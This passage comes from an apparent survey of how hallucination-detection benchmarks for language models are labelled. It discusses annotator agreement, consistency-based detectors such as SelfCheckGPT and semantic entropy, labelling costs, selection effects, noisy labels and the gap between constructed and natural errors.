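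| TRIVIA+ | Supplied documents, some very long | One sentence | Fleiss's kappa 0.46 |

AuthenHallu's low agreement fits the idea that a reference helps annotators agree, but TRIVIA+ doesn't, because its annotators had the relevant documents and agreed least of all. The evidence from constructed errors is also inconclusive. *HalluVerse25* (2025) showed annotators each edited sentence beside its original, yet kappa was only 0.72–0.81. These annotators had to name the type of error as well as notice it.

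A better explanation is that agreement depends on how much work remains once the annotator has the reference. An annotator can compare "1945" with a one-line answer at a glance, but checking a sentence against a very long document means searching the document and then deciding whether a loosely related passage supports the sentence.

Comparisons within a single dataset support this, because the reference stays the same and only the judgement changes. Annotators of HalluTruthQA, the second dataset in the Halluscoring competition, reached agreement of 0.92 on whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 on its broad type and 0.80 on its detailed type. In RAGTruth, agreement fell from 91.8% on responses to 78.8% on spans. A reference therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, but it can help. The clearest evidence comes from HaDes, whose pilot failed without the original texts. Annotators of the finished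 dataset had those texts and reached an alpha of 0.87.

The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable because their statistics, tasks, languages and annotators differ. Kappa also depends on the share of items that annotators call hallucinations. If two people match on 90% of items and each calls half of them hallucinations, kappa is 0.80. If each calls 95% of them hallucinations, 90% agreement is slightly less than chance would produce, and kappa is about −0.05. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label. On TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues measured 77% accuracy for single annotators and 89% where two agreed.

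Annotators can also agree closely and still all miss the same errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from existing human notes on errors in summaries and found that the notes often left errors out. The researchers had a language model suggest further errors and reviewed each suggestion themselves, which raised the total from 1,627 to 2,131. They also removed 181 examples in which they could not decide whether a suggestion was right. Kappa was 0.73 on 150 examples that two of them reviewed. The second pass was biased too, because reviewers who see only a model's suggestions will still miss what the model missed.

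A benchmark can be hard for detectors even when its labels are reliable. In *Halluscoring 2026*, the best detector on new questions and the best on answers by unfamiliar models each reached an AUROC of 0.77. Both read only the question and the answer. The best detector on new questions had scored 0.94 on the development set, which included easier questions from HalluTruthQA. The test used only HalluScore questions that the builders had selected because they consistently made models hallucinate.

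In the competition's second task, teams had to flag hallucinations and then choose the right answer from six options. On general-knowledge questions, all four teams scored higher when their systems could see the options before deciding whether an answer was hallucinated. The winner improved from 83.5 to 85.7 and the third-placed team from 63.3 to 77.6.

### What studies leave out

Many researchers do not publish agreement figures, so readers cannot weigh them. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination, found by searching 12,418 papers from leading language-technology venues between 2019 and 2024. Nearly half of the evaluations concerned summarization. Many compared text generators rather than building detection benchmarks, but they relied on the same kind of labelling.

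Of the 64 evaluations, 27 were reported without an agreement figure, and for seven of those the paper didn't give the number of annotators either. Over 60% of the evaluations were reported without any description of quality checks such as training or a pilot round, 37 without the annotators' pay, and 18 without guidelines. Five lacked a definition of hallucination, and for 11 it was unclear what the annotators had checked the text against. Only eight included all ten details that Schmidtová and colleagues considered essential. Their survey has a similar weakness, because one researcher read each paper and the team measured no agreement, although two members later rechecked the entries.

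Of the 37 evaluations with an agreement figure, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and only two low. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers who got poor agreement may have chosen not to report it. If so, published kappas overstate how well annotators usually agree about hallucinations.

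## Labelling generated sentences against each other

Hand labelling is slow largely because annotators must find evidence about each statement. Researchers can avoid this search by sampling several outputs from one model and comparing them. If one output gives Ada Lovelace's birth year as 1815 and another gives 1825, an annotator can tell that at least one is false without looking her up. A consistency label records whether two generated texts agree or contradict each other, regardless of whether either is true.

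### What four answers can establish

Suppose a researcher asks a model four times for a sentence about Lovelace's early life and gets these answers:

- A: "She was born in 1815."
- B: "She was born in 1825."
- C: "Her year of birth was 1825."
- D: "She studied mathematics as a girl."

| Pairs | Consistency label | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and A–C | Contradiction | At least one answer in each pair is false |
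| B–C | Agreement | Both are true or both are false |
| A–D, B–D and C–D | Neither | Nothing |

These labels leave three possibilities: only A is right about the year, only B and C are right, or all three are wrong. A is right, but a majority vote would choose 1825. If all four answers had given 1825, an annotator would have found no contradictions even though every answer was false.

Answer D doesn't give the year. A researcher could leave the answer out, count it as half a contradiction, or count it as failing to support the other answers. The last option penalizes true details that seldom appear in a model's answers.

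### How SelfCheckGPT turns comparison into a score

SelfCheckGPT makes this kind of comparison automatically. Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write one main passage about each person, using settings that favour the most likely words, and then 20 more passages with more randomness. They built five versions of the detector, each with a different way of comparing the main passage's sentences with the 20 samples.

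One version uses an NLI model, which scores how strongly a sampled passage *Sⁿ* entails or contradicts a sentence *rᵢ*. If *z_e* is the raw entailment score and *z_c* the raw contradiction score, then

P(contradict | *rᵢ*, *Sⁿ*) = exp(*z_c*) / (exp(*z_e*) + exp(*z_c*)).

The sentence's hallucination score is the average over the *N* samples:

S_NLI(*i*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ P(contradict | *rᵢ*, *Sⁿ*).

NLI models also score a third option, "neutral", for texts that neither support nor contradict each other, but the formula omits it. A sample that neither supports nor contradicts the sentence therefore still affects the result. If its entailment and contradiction scores are equal, it contributes 0.5. If the contradiction score is one point higher, it contributes 0.73, even when the neutral score is far above both.

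Another version asks a language model whether each sampled passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the detector again takes the average. A sample that doesn't mention what the sentence claims doesn't support it, so the right reply is "No", the same as for a contradiction. The table shows this version applied to two sentences, with the four Lovelace answers as the samples.

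| Sentence | A | B | C | D | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace was born in 1815 (true) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Lovelace was born in 1825 (false) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The true sentence gets the worse score. Leaving out D changes the scores to 0.67 and 0.33, which are still in the wrong order.

SelfCheckGPT measures disagreement between passages, so Manakul and colleagues needed factual labels to find out whether disagreement predicts falsehood. Consistency labels would have tested only whether the detector compared the passages correctly. Disagreement was a good sign of falsehood in these GPT-3 biographies. On the hand-labelled sentences, the yes-or-no version reached an AUPRC of 93.4 for finding inaccurate sentences and the NLI version 92.5, compared with 73.0 for guessing.

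The yes-or-no version did even better when the researchers replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. Its AUPRC for finding accurate sentences rose from 67.1 to 73.1, and its correlation with the human scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

Later consistency detectors are also tested against factual labels. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) turn each name or number in a text into a question and ask a model to answer it again. In their example, a text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006, the new answer replaces 2006 with 2022, and the detector flags the mismatch. They tested the method on labelled biographies written by GPT-3 and on questions with known answers.

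Testing a sampling detector requires several outputs for each prompt as well as factual labels. Edited text works poorly for this because the sampled model did not write the error. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) knew of only one dataset designed for testing such detectors, the GPT-3 biographies. They built a second, FavaMultiSamples, from the data of Mishra and colleagues. Their detector compares single facts instead of sentences. In its simplest form, a fact's score is the share of samples that lack it, so a sample that omits the fact counts as evidence of error even if nothing in it contradicts the fact.

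### Contradictions that people labelled

In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had people label contradictions directly. Four models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, each wrote three descriptions of each of 30 subjects, including Homer Simpson and a stadium in Indonesia. For each sentence, the same model also wrote an alternative to compare it with.

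To make sure that both sentences addressed the same point, the researchers gave the model the preceding text and part of a fact from the original sentence, such as "He; was born", and asked it to fill in the rest. With this prompt, 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences produced a contradiction. Asking ChatGPT to continue the text produced contradictions for only 5.1%, because the new sentence often concerned something else. Asking it to rephrase the original produced them for 0.2%, because a rephrasing keeps the meaning. The measured contradiction rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers obtain the second sentence.

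One annotator labelled all the pairs and two others divided the same pairs between them. Cohen's kappa between the first annotator and each of the others was 0.89 and 0.83. Both values are higher than the 0.75 for whether GPT-3's sentences were accurate, although the texts and annotators differed. Mündler and colleagues used the labels to test how well models recognize contradictions. ChatGPT reached an F1 of 0.84 on sentence pairs it had generated, while the smaller Vicuna-13B reached 0.39 on the same pairs because it missed three-quarters of the contradictions.

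The annotators also checked whether the sentences were true. In one pair, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955 in one sentence and in 1960 in the other. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957, so both were wrong. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, so replacing a suspect sentence with its alternative would often leave an error.

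Annotators marked both sentences non-factual in 63.1% of pairs, but this percentage depends on a strict rule that a sentence was non-factual if they could not find support for it online. In 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions, online text could not settle the disputed information. If annotators marked both sentences non-factual in all of these pairs, they also did so in about 43% of the remaining pairs ((63.1 − 35.2) / (100 − 35.2)).

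### Sorting answers by meaning

When answers are short, a researcher can sort all the sampled answers into groups by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used this approach in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

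Their method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. It then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. If *p_c* is the probability of group *c*, estimated in the simplest version by its share of the answers, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c *p_c* ln *p_c*.

The four Lovelace answers form three groups, {A}, {B, C} and {D}, with shares of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the entropy is 1.04. The answer that gives no year forms its own group, which adds to the apparent uncertainty. The entropy would be 0 if all four answers gave the same year, whether 1825 or 1815.

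The grouping can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method separated the answers and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, who introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), checked the automatic grouping by labelling by hand whether answers meant the same thing, using 300 samples from each of two question-answering datasets. Their NLI model was right on 92.7% of the samples from TriviaQA and 95.3% of those from CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage. In another check, on answers sampled much more randomly, it was right on only 61 of 100, because many of the answers were nonsense. For the 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues compared several models as judges of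 entailment and chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers, partly because it agreed well with human raters.

Testing semantic entropy also required factual labels. For question answering, GPT-4 compared each model's answer with a reference. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 on this task, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated over exact wordings instead of meanings. For biographies, 150 of GPT-4's claims were labelled by hand, and 45 were found to be false.

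### How many judgments comparison takes

Judging whether a sentence is consistent with a passage takes less research than fact-checking it, but each sentence must be compared with many passages. The 1,908 GPT-3 sentences need one factual judgment each, whereas comparing each with 20 sampled passages takes 38,160 judgments. Comparing by hand would save time only if each judgment took less than a twentieth as long as a factual check.

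If a factual check takes five minutes, the 1,908 checks would take 159 hours. The 38,160 comparisons would take just as long at 15 seconds each. An annotator could save time by reading each sampled passage once and judging about eight sentences against it. Reading all 238 × 20 = 4,760 passages at half a minute each would still take about 40 hours, so comparison would be the slower method if each judgment took more than about 11 seconds.

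Using only four samples per passage would reduce the number of comparisons to 7,632, each of which could take up to 75 seconds. Manakul and colleagues found that the yes-or-no version's correlation with human passage scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76 when they used four samples instead of 20.

Comparing every pair among 20 short answers takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 judgments. Someone who looked up the right answer once could instead compare each of the 20 with it. Sorting the answers into groups by meaning can also reduce the work, because an annotator compares each new answer with just one member of each existing group. This takes 19 comparisons if all the answers mean the same thing and 190 if they all differ. Sorting doesn't work if the annotator judges only whether answers are compatible, because two answers that contradict each other can both be compatible with a third. For example, "born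 in the nineteenth century" is compatible with both 1815 and 1825.

Factual checks can take much longer than five minutes. Mündler and colleagues had annotators read the Wikipedia articles on everything a sentence pair mentioned, then related articles and translated versions, and search the web if those were not enough. The annotators still could not settle many disputes. Consistency labels are most useful in such cases, because they show that a model has made an error even when nobody can find out the truth.

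### Errors that a model repeats

Comparing samples cannot reveal an error that appears in all of them. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same thing as the original. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples. The table shows the detectors' AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to science questions.

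| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average word probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.36–0.54 on repeated errors and 0.82–0.92 on varying ones. It fails on repeated errors almost by definition, since an answer that never changes in meaning has an entropy of about zero. It can score below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary. The other detectors' results are more informative, because those detectors don't compare samples and still did worse on repeated errors.

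Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. This share affects the scores of sampling detectors. If 20% of the errors in a benchmark are repeated, semantic entropy's AUROCs in the table combine to about 0.80 (0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.88). If 60% are repeated, the same detector's combined AUROC is about 0.63.

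The share varies between models. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls repeated errors "Ghost" hallucinations and varying ones "Flickering", and reports that the same prompt can produce different kinds in different models. The share also depends on the questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy reached only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions that models may have learned from people and repeat with confidence.

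The problem may extend to detectors that do not compare samples. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) reports that, across 16 models, detection scores separated answers that stayed the same across different prompts from answers that changed. The scores were much worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, which is what most benchmarks label.

Comparing models can expose some repeated errors, because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. To use this difference, Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes produced the gains in the last row of the table, but training them required answers already labelled correct or incorrect.

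## What labels cost and how cheaper labels distort results

Researchers who collect natural errors also have to pay for labels on correct outputs, and most outputs may be correct. If a model hallucinates in 5% of its outputs, a team that wants 500 hallucinations needs to label about 500 / 0.05 = 10,000 outputs. With three annotators per output, that takes about 30,000 judgments, 28,500 of them on correct outputs. A team that writes errors into true text can choose the ratio of errors to correct texts. With 500 of each, three annotators would make only 3,000 judgments.

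A hallucination rate of 5% is realistic. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), annotators found hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's responses in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and in 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. At those rates, annotators would have to label about 11,400 GPT-4 responses to find 500 that contain hallucinations, but only about 980 Llama-2-7B responses.

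### What researchers have paid

For HaDes, Liu, Zhang and colleagues paid $0.15 per judgment, each a simple comparison between one changed word and the original text. The 71,226 judgments cost about $10,700, or $0.98 for each of the 10,954 items kept in the dataset.

Natural outputs usually take longer to check, and the published prices vary with the outputs' length and difficulty. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses* (2024), Zhang, Gangal and colleagues had people check short chatbot replies against a few supplied facts. For *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), three freelancers assessed 150 samples of medical summaries for a little over $3,700. Niu and colleagues did not publish the total cost of RAGTruth, but Rykov and colleagues estimated that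 labelling its question-answering part cost roughly $3,000.

| Natural outputs | Minutes per annotator | Cost per item | Cost of 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies (Zhang and colleagues) | – | $0.20 | $2,000 |
| Answers from documents (RAGTruth, estimated) | 0.6 (implied) | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Paragraphs of about 21 claims (*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*) | 3–5 | $2 | $20,000 |
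| Biographies (Min and colleagues) | 10–16 (implied) | $4 | $40,000 |
| Medical summaries | 10–20 | $25 | $250,000 |

The implied times are the cost divided by the hourly pay. For RAGTruth, this gives only 36 seconds per response, so the $3,000 estimate may be low, although annotators saved time by reading the source once for six responses. The costs also cover different amounts of checking. Three people assessed every medical sample, whereas most of the biographies and paragraphs had one annotator each.

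The cost of finding an error depends on how many errors each text contains. InstructGPT's biographies averaged 26 facts, 43% of them unsupported, so a $4 check of one biography found about 11 errors, at roughly $0.35 each. If a better model made only one error per 20 biographies, finding each error would cost $80.

Constructed errors are much cheaper than hand-labelled outputs. Zhang and colleagues paid $0.006–0.008 per response to have GPT-4 rewrite chatbot replies into false and faithful versions. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) describes two benchmarks for testing measures of summary quality, both built by having a model insert errors. They cost about $326 in total, including $222 for the insertions.

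Even paying people to verify constructed items can cost very little. *DreamRealm* (2026), an image benchmark, had annotators judge whether an edited picture supported a proposed response. Each annotator reviewed 500 samples an hour, or about one every seven seconds, at a cost of CNY 0.0568 per sample, less than one US cent. They worked this fast partly because they could discard any sample they were unsure about.

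A third way to save money is to keep natural or elicited outputs and have a model label them. GPT-4o's labels for PsiloQA cost about $0.008 per answer, less than 2% of the estimated price of a human-labelled RAGTruth response. The difference has probably grown since. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the price of GPT-4 had fallen to less than an eighth of its level a year earlier, while human pay was slowly rising.

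### How far extra annotators improve the labels

To label TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues trained 18 fluent English speakers in two rounds, audited their work and gave feedback on systematic mistakes. The annotators labelled each sentence of an answer "supported", "contradicted", "not mentioned" or "supplementary". They used "supplementary" for remarks irrelevant to the question.

These distinctions can be subtle. In one example from the guidelines, an answer names Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer and gives his view of a *Toy Story* sequel. The article includes his view but does not identify Pixar's chief creative officer, so the correct label is "not mentioned". After the training, single annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

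Chen and colleagues therefore collected several labels for each sentence. For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence, and two more were added if the first pair disagreed. If the four labels had no three-to-one majority, another two annotators were added. Chen and colleagues then used the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's error rate by comparing their labels with everyone else's, and removed several weak annotators. Three people labelled each of the remaining samples.

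The gain from voting depends on whether annotators make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *p* on a two-way label, a majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.77, this is 0.87. Five independent annotators would reach 0.92.

The 89% figure suggests that the annotators' errors were not fully independent. If two annotators were each right 77% of the time and made errors independently, they would be right in about 92% of the cases where they agreed on a two-way label (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)). If the 77% refers to the four-way labels, the expected figure would be even higher, because two mistaken annotators would often choose different wrong labels.

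Annotators make shared errors when some sentences are hard for everyone. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the sentences, but only 25% of the time on the rest because the evidence is buried in a long document. Their average accuracy is still 77%. A majority of three would be right on 97% of the easy sentences and 16% of the hard ones, or 81% overall. Adding more annotators would never raise the total much above 81%, because most of them would miss the same details. When two annotators agreed, they would be right 85% of the time. The real figure, 89%, is between this and what fully independent errors would give.

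TRIVIA+'s safeguards do little about such errors. The first-round procedure stops as soon as two annotators make the same mistake. The Dawid–Skene model can even rate a careful annotator as less accurate for finding an unsupported detail that the others missed. Removing the weaker annotators should still have improved the labels, so the final accuracy may be above 87%.

Label errors may also explain part of the drop in detectors' scores on long documents. A language model prompted as a judge reached an F1 of 0.71 on documents of under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those of over 5,000. A fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors get much worse on long documents, but people also make more mistakes when they have more text to search. Hallucinations were also less prevalent in the long documents, at 28% compared with 40% in the short ones, which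 alone would lower the F1 of a detector that flags everything from 0.57 to 0.43.

### Choosing which outputs to label

A team can save money by labelling only the outputs most likely to be wrong. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues gave an unnamed commercial model questions from five existing datasets, along with the source documents. They kept the questions where the model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer, meaning the two shared few words. They then gave the same questions to two smaller models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral-8x7B.

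In the finished benchmark, 1,123 of the 3,224 answers are hallucinations, so annotators labelled about three answers per hallucination. At a prevalence of 5%, they would have had to label 20. The errors are natural because nobody changed the models' words, but they are not a representative sample of the models' errors.

The filter tends to exclude wrong answers that resemble the right one. If the reference is "10 December 1815" and the model answers "10 December 1825", two of the three words match and the ROUGE-L score is 0.67. The filter would therefore discard an error that a reader might overlook.

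Chen and colleagues acknowledged this risk and tested for it. They compared answers scoring below 0.01 with answers scoring between 0.01 and 0.1, and found that three detectors' AUROCs differed by no more than about 0.05 between the two groups. But both groups had passed the filter, so the comparison doesn't show how well detectors would find errors in answers with more overlap.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built *FaithBench* from summaries on which existing detectors disagreed, reasoning that labelling obvious hallucinations wastes annotators' time because detectors already catch them. They took ten models' summaries of the same passages from a public leaderboard and ran five detectors on them. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed passages that were garbled or contained stray text such as advertisements. This left 660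 summaries.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled the summaries. They could mark a hallucination as "benign" if it was true or reasonable, and as "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination. When they worked alone, agreement was as low as zero in some cases. Discussing their disagreements raised Krippendorff's alpha to 0.75 for telling clearly consistent summaries from clearly bad ones. When the analysis also covered the benign and questionable labels, alpha was 0.58. The discussion may have corrected oversights, but it also means the final labels weren't independent.

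All 12 detectors that Bao and colleagues tested had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct texts passed. The scores are low partly because Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which detectors disagreed. Suppose two detectors are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently. On 1,000 summaries they will disagree on about 180, and exactly one of them will be right each time. If a benchmark consists of those 180 summaries, each detector will be right on about 90 and score about 50%.

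With five detectors, the selection constrains their scores less strictly but still pushes them towards the middle. The five used for selection averaged 51.5%. The seven others averaged 53.7%, so the summaries were also hard for detectors that had no part in choosing them, although several of those seven are closely related to the five. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of models and detectors apply only to challenging samples.

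Selecting by disagreement also tends to leave out the errors that every detector misses. If all five detectors mark a false summary as correct, it counts as undisputed. A benchmark meant to find the blind spots of current detectors needs these errors most.

Other selection rules make a test easier. People rated Zhang and colleagues' chatbot replies on a scale from strong hallucination to strong faithfulness. The researchers put the 312 replies with clear ratings in the test set and used the other 90 for development, so detectors were tested on the replies that people found easiest to judge. HaDes combines both kinds of selection, because a model picked the less obvious items for labelling and the researchers then dropped the ones without a consensus.

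Labelling a small random sample of the discarded outputs is an inexpensive safeguard. If a team labels every disputed summary and a random tenth of the undisputed ones, it can count each labelled undisputed summary ten times when it calculates a detector's score. The score then estimates performance on all the summaries, and the team still saves most of the labelling cost. A team can also avoid selecting for difficulty and accept a smaller benchmark, as Ren and colleagues did with the 800 responses in AuthenHallu.

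### Testing detectors against a model's labels

Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when the labels themselves are cheap. They replaced TRIVIA+'s human labels with four noisy sets:

- **Model judge.** A commercial language model labels each answer, using a fixed prompt. It was right on 74.9% of answers.
- **Dissenting worker.** The researchers pick annotators at random and restore all of their labels that the majority had overruled, as if nobody had noticed that these people needed more training.
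- **Dissenting label.** The researchers restore overruled labels at random, whoever gave them.
- **Random flip.** The researchers reverse labels at random.

They set the last three to 15% noise and scored five detectors on every set. The detectors are a version of SelfCheckGPT, the model judge itself, a few-shot judge, an optimized judge and a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model. The few-shot judge uses the model judge's prompt plus three examples that the model judge had got wrong, and the optimized judge uses a rewritten version of that longer prompt. The table gives their F1 scores.

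| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Model judge | Few-shot judge | Optimized judge | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Model judge | 0.763 | – | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flip | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.620 |

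When scored against the model judge's labels, the few-shot judge's F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.929. Its prompt extends the one that produced those labels, so the two judges made many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as correct. Someone who had only these labels would think the few-shot judge had nearly solved the task.

The F1 scores of SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model also rose, but their accuracy fell, from 0.757 to 0.747 and from 0.727 to 0.685 respectively. Their F1 probably rose because the judge labelled more answers as hallucinations than people did, and F1 tends to rise with prevalence. The judge's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 48% of answers, while people flagged 35%. But the few-shot judge's accuracy rose from 0.738 to 0.930. A model's labels therefore favour detectors that resemble it, and can change how detectors rank. On human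 labels, SelfCheckGPT scored slightly above the optimized judge, but on the model's labels it scored 0.15 below.

Random flips lower scores in a more predictable way. If a detector's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the labels are reversed, its measured accuracy should be

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The first term covers correct predictions whose labels stay correct, and the second covers wrong predictions that match a wrong label. For the few-shot judge, with *a* = 0.738 and *e* = 0.15, the formula gives 0.667, close to the 0.656 that Chen and colleagues measured.

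The dissenting-worker labels barely changed the scores, even though 15% of them were wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mainly about borderline answers, which detectors often get wrong too. Changing the label on such an answer can turn a detector's error into a success as easily as a success into an error. But this doesn't explain why the dissenting-label set, which also uses disputed answers, lowered F1 by 0.03–0.06.

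### Training detectors on noisy labels

Noisy labels did less damage in training. The few-shot judge needs only three labelled examples, and its F1 stayed between 0.685 and 0.692 whichever set of labels they came from. The fine-tuned model, which learns from the whole training set, was more sensitive to noise. Measured against human test labels, its F1 fell from 0.663 to 0.643 after training on the model judge's labels, and to 0.631–0.638 with the other three kinds of noise.

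These differences are small for a test of 645 responses, where chance alone could move a detector's accuracy by about three percentage points. The fine-tuned model's accuracy even rose slightly, from 0.727 to 0.732, after training on randomly flipped labels. In their introduction, Chen and colleagues list as a finding that noise tied to particular items, unlike random noise, significantly hinders detection. But in their results section they report no significant difference between the two kinds of noise in training, and the numbers support that conclusion.

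Zhang and colleagues also found that a detector can learn from poor labels. They checked rewritten versions of 100 chatbot responses and found that 49% of those meant to be faithful still contained hallucinations, often because GPT-4 had failed to correct errors already in the responses. Only 5% of the versions meant to be false were faithful. A small model trained on such data still reached an F1 of 0.76 (averaged over the two classes) on the human-labelled test, higher than any of the untrained detectors they tried. They accepted imperfect data because they used it for training, not evaluation.

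### How labelled outputs age

Even perfect labels describe only the models that wrote the outputs. Chen and colleagues published TRIVIA+ in 2026, but all three of its models date from 2024 or earlier. They acknowledge that the most up-to-date models keep changing.

Zhang and colleagues ran one GPT-3.5 detector on four datasets of model outputs. Its F1 score was 0.780 on outputs from 2020, 0.694 on those from 2021, 0.576 on those from early 2023 and 0.130 on those from late 2023, which included outputs from GPT-4. They interpret the decline as evidence that newer models' hallucinations are harder to detect.

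That may be true, but F1 also falls as hallucinations become rarer. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 40% of correct outputs would have an F1 of 0.73 if 50% of outputs were hallucinated, but 0.17 if 5% were. The four datasets also differ in their tasks and labelling rules, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

Newer models also hallucinate at different rates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence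 Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates leave out the questions a model got right, so they are higher than the prevalence a benchmark builder would see. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, which is about 5% of all questions. Collecting 500 wrong answers from it would take about 10,800 questions. A model with the same accuracy that guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would be wrong on 25% of all questions, so 2,000 questions would be enough. A benchmark made from the second model's outputs could therefore have five times the prevalence of one made from Gemini 4 Carbon's, even with the same questions.

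Running new models on old questions is not enough to solve this, because questions go out of date too. For the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, along with those it had already made public. It also revised questions that were ambiguous or wrong and added new ones.

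## How constructed errors differ from model errors

Constructed errors are cheap, but that only helps if a detector's score on them indicates how well it would find natural errors. The argument that it may not has four steps:

1. A detector's score describes the items in the test.
2. Constructed errors have different features from natural errors.
3. Detectors rely on those features.
4. A score on constructed errors may therefore not hold for natural ones.

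### The argument and the reply

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute, but whether the second and third hold depends on the dataset and the detector. Suppose every false answer in a benchmark ends with a full stop and no correct answer does. A classifier trained on that benchmark will probably learn to detect full stops, and its score won't show how well it detects errors elsewhere. A detector that checks each answer against an encyclopedia will be unaffected. The argument is therefore strongest for detectors trained on the benchmark's own examples. It also applies to some extent to other detectors, because constructed errors may be easier or harder to check than model errors.

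*UHGEval*, a benchmark of news articles continued by Chinese language models, argues that if a builder controls how the errors arise, it is difficult to tell whether a model would ever make them on its own.

A defender of constructed errors can reply that labelled outputs have the same problem, because an old model's errors also differ from a new one's. Friel and Sanyal found a clear example in SummEval, a collection of news summaries by 24 older models with human ratings of their consistency. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with those ratings, slightly above their own detector's 0.43. GPTScore, which did almost exactly as well as perplexity on SummEval, averaged an AUROC of only 0.52 on RealHall, their set of newer outputs.

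Some of the 24 models that produced the SummEval summaries wrote near-gibberish. In one summary, a football team nicknamed the Foxes "host the foxes". A detector could do well on such text by noticing bad English, which is little help with models that write fluently. Errors had also become rarer in newer models' summaries. GPT-4 flagged hallucinations in 20% of the SummEval summaries but in only 3% of ChatGPT's summaries of the same articles.

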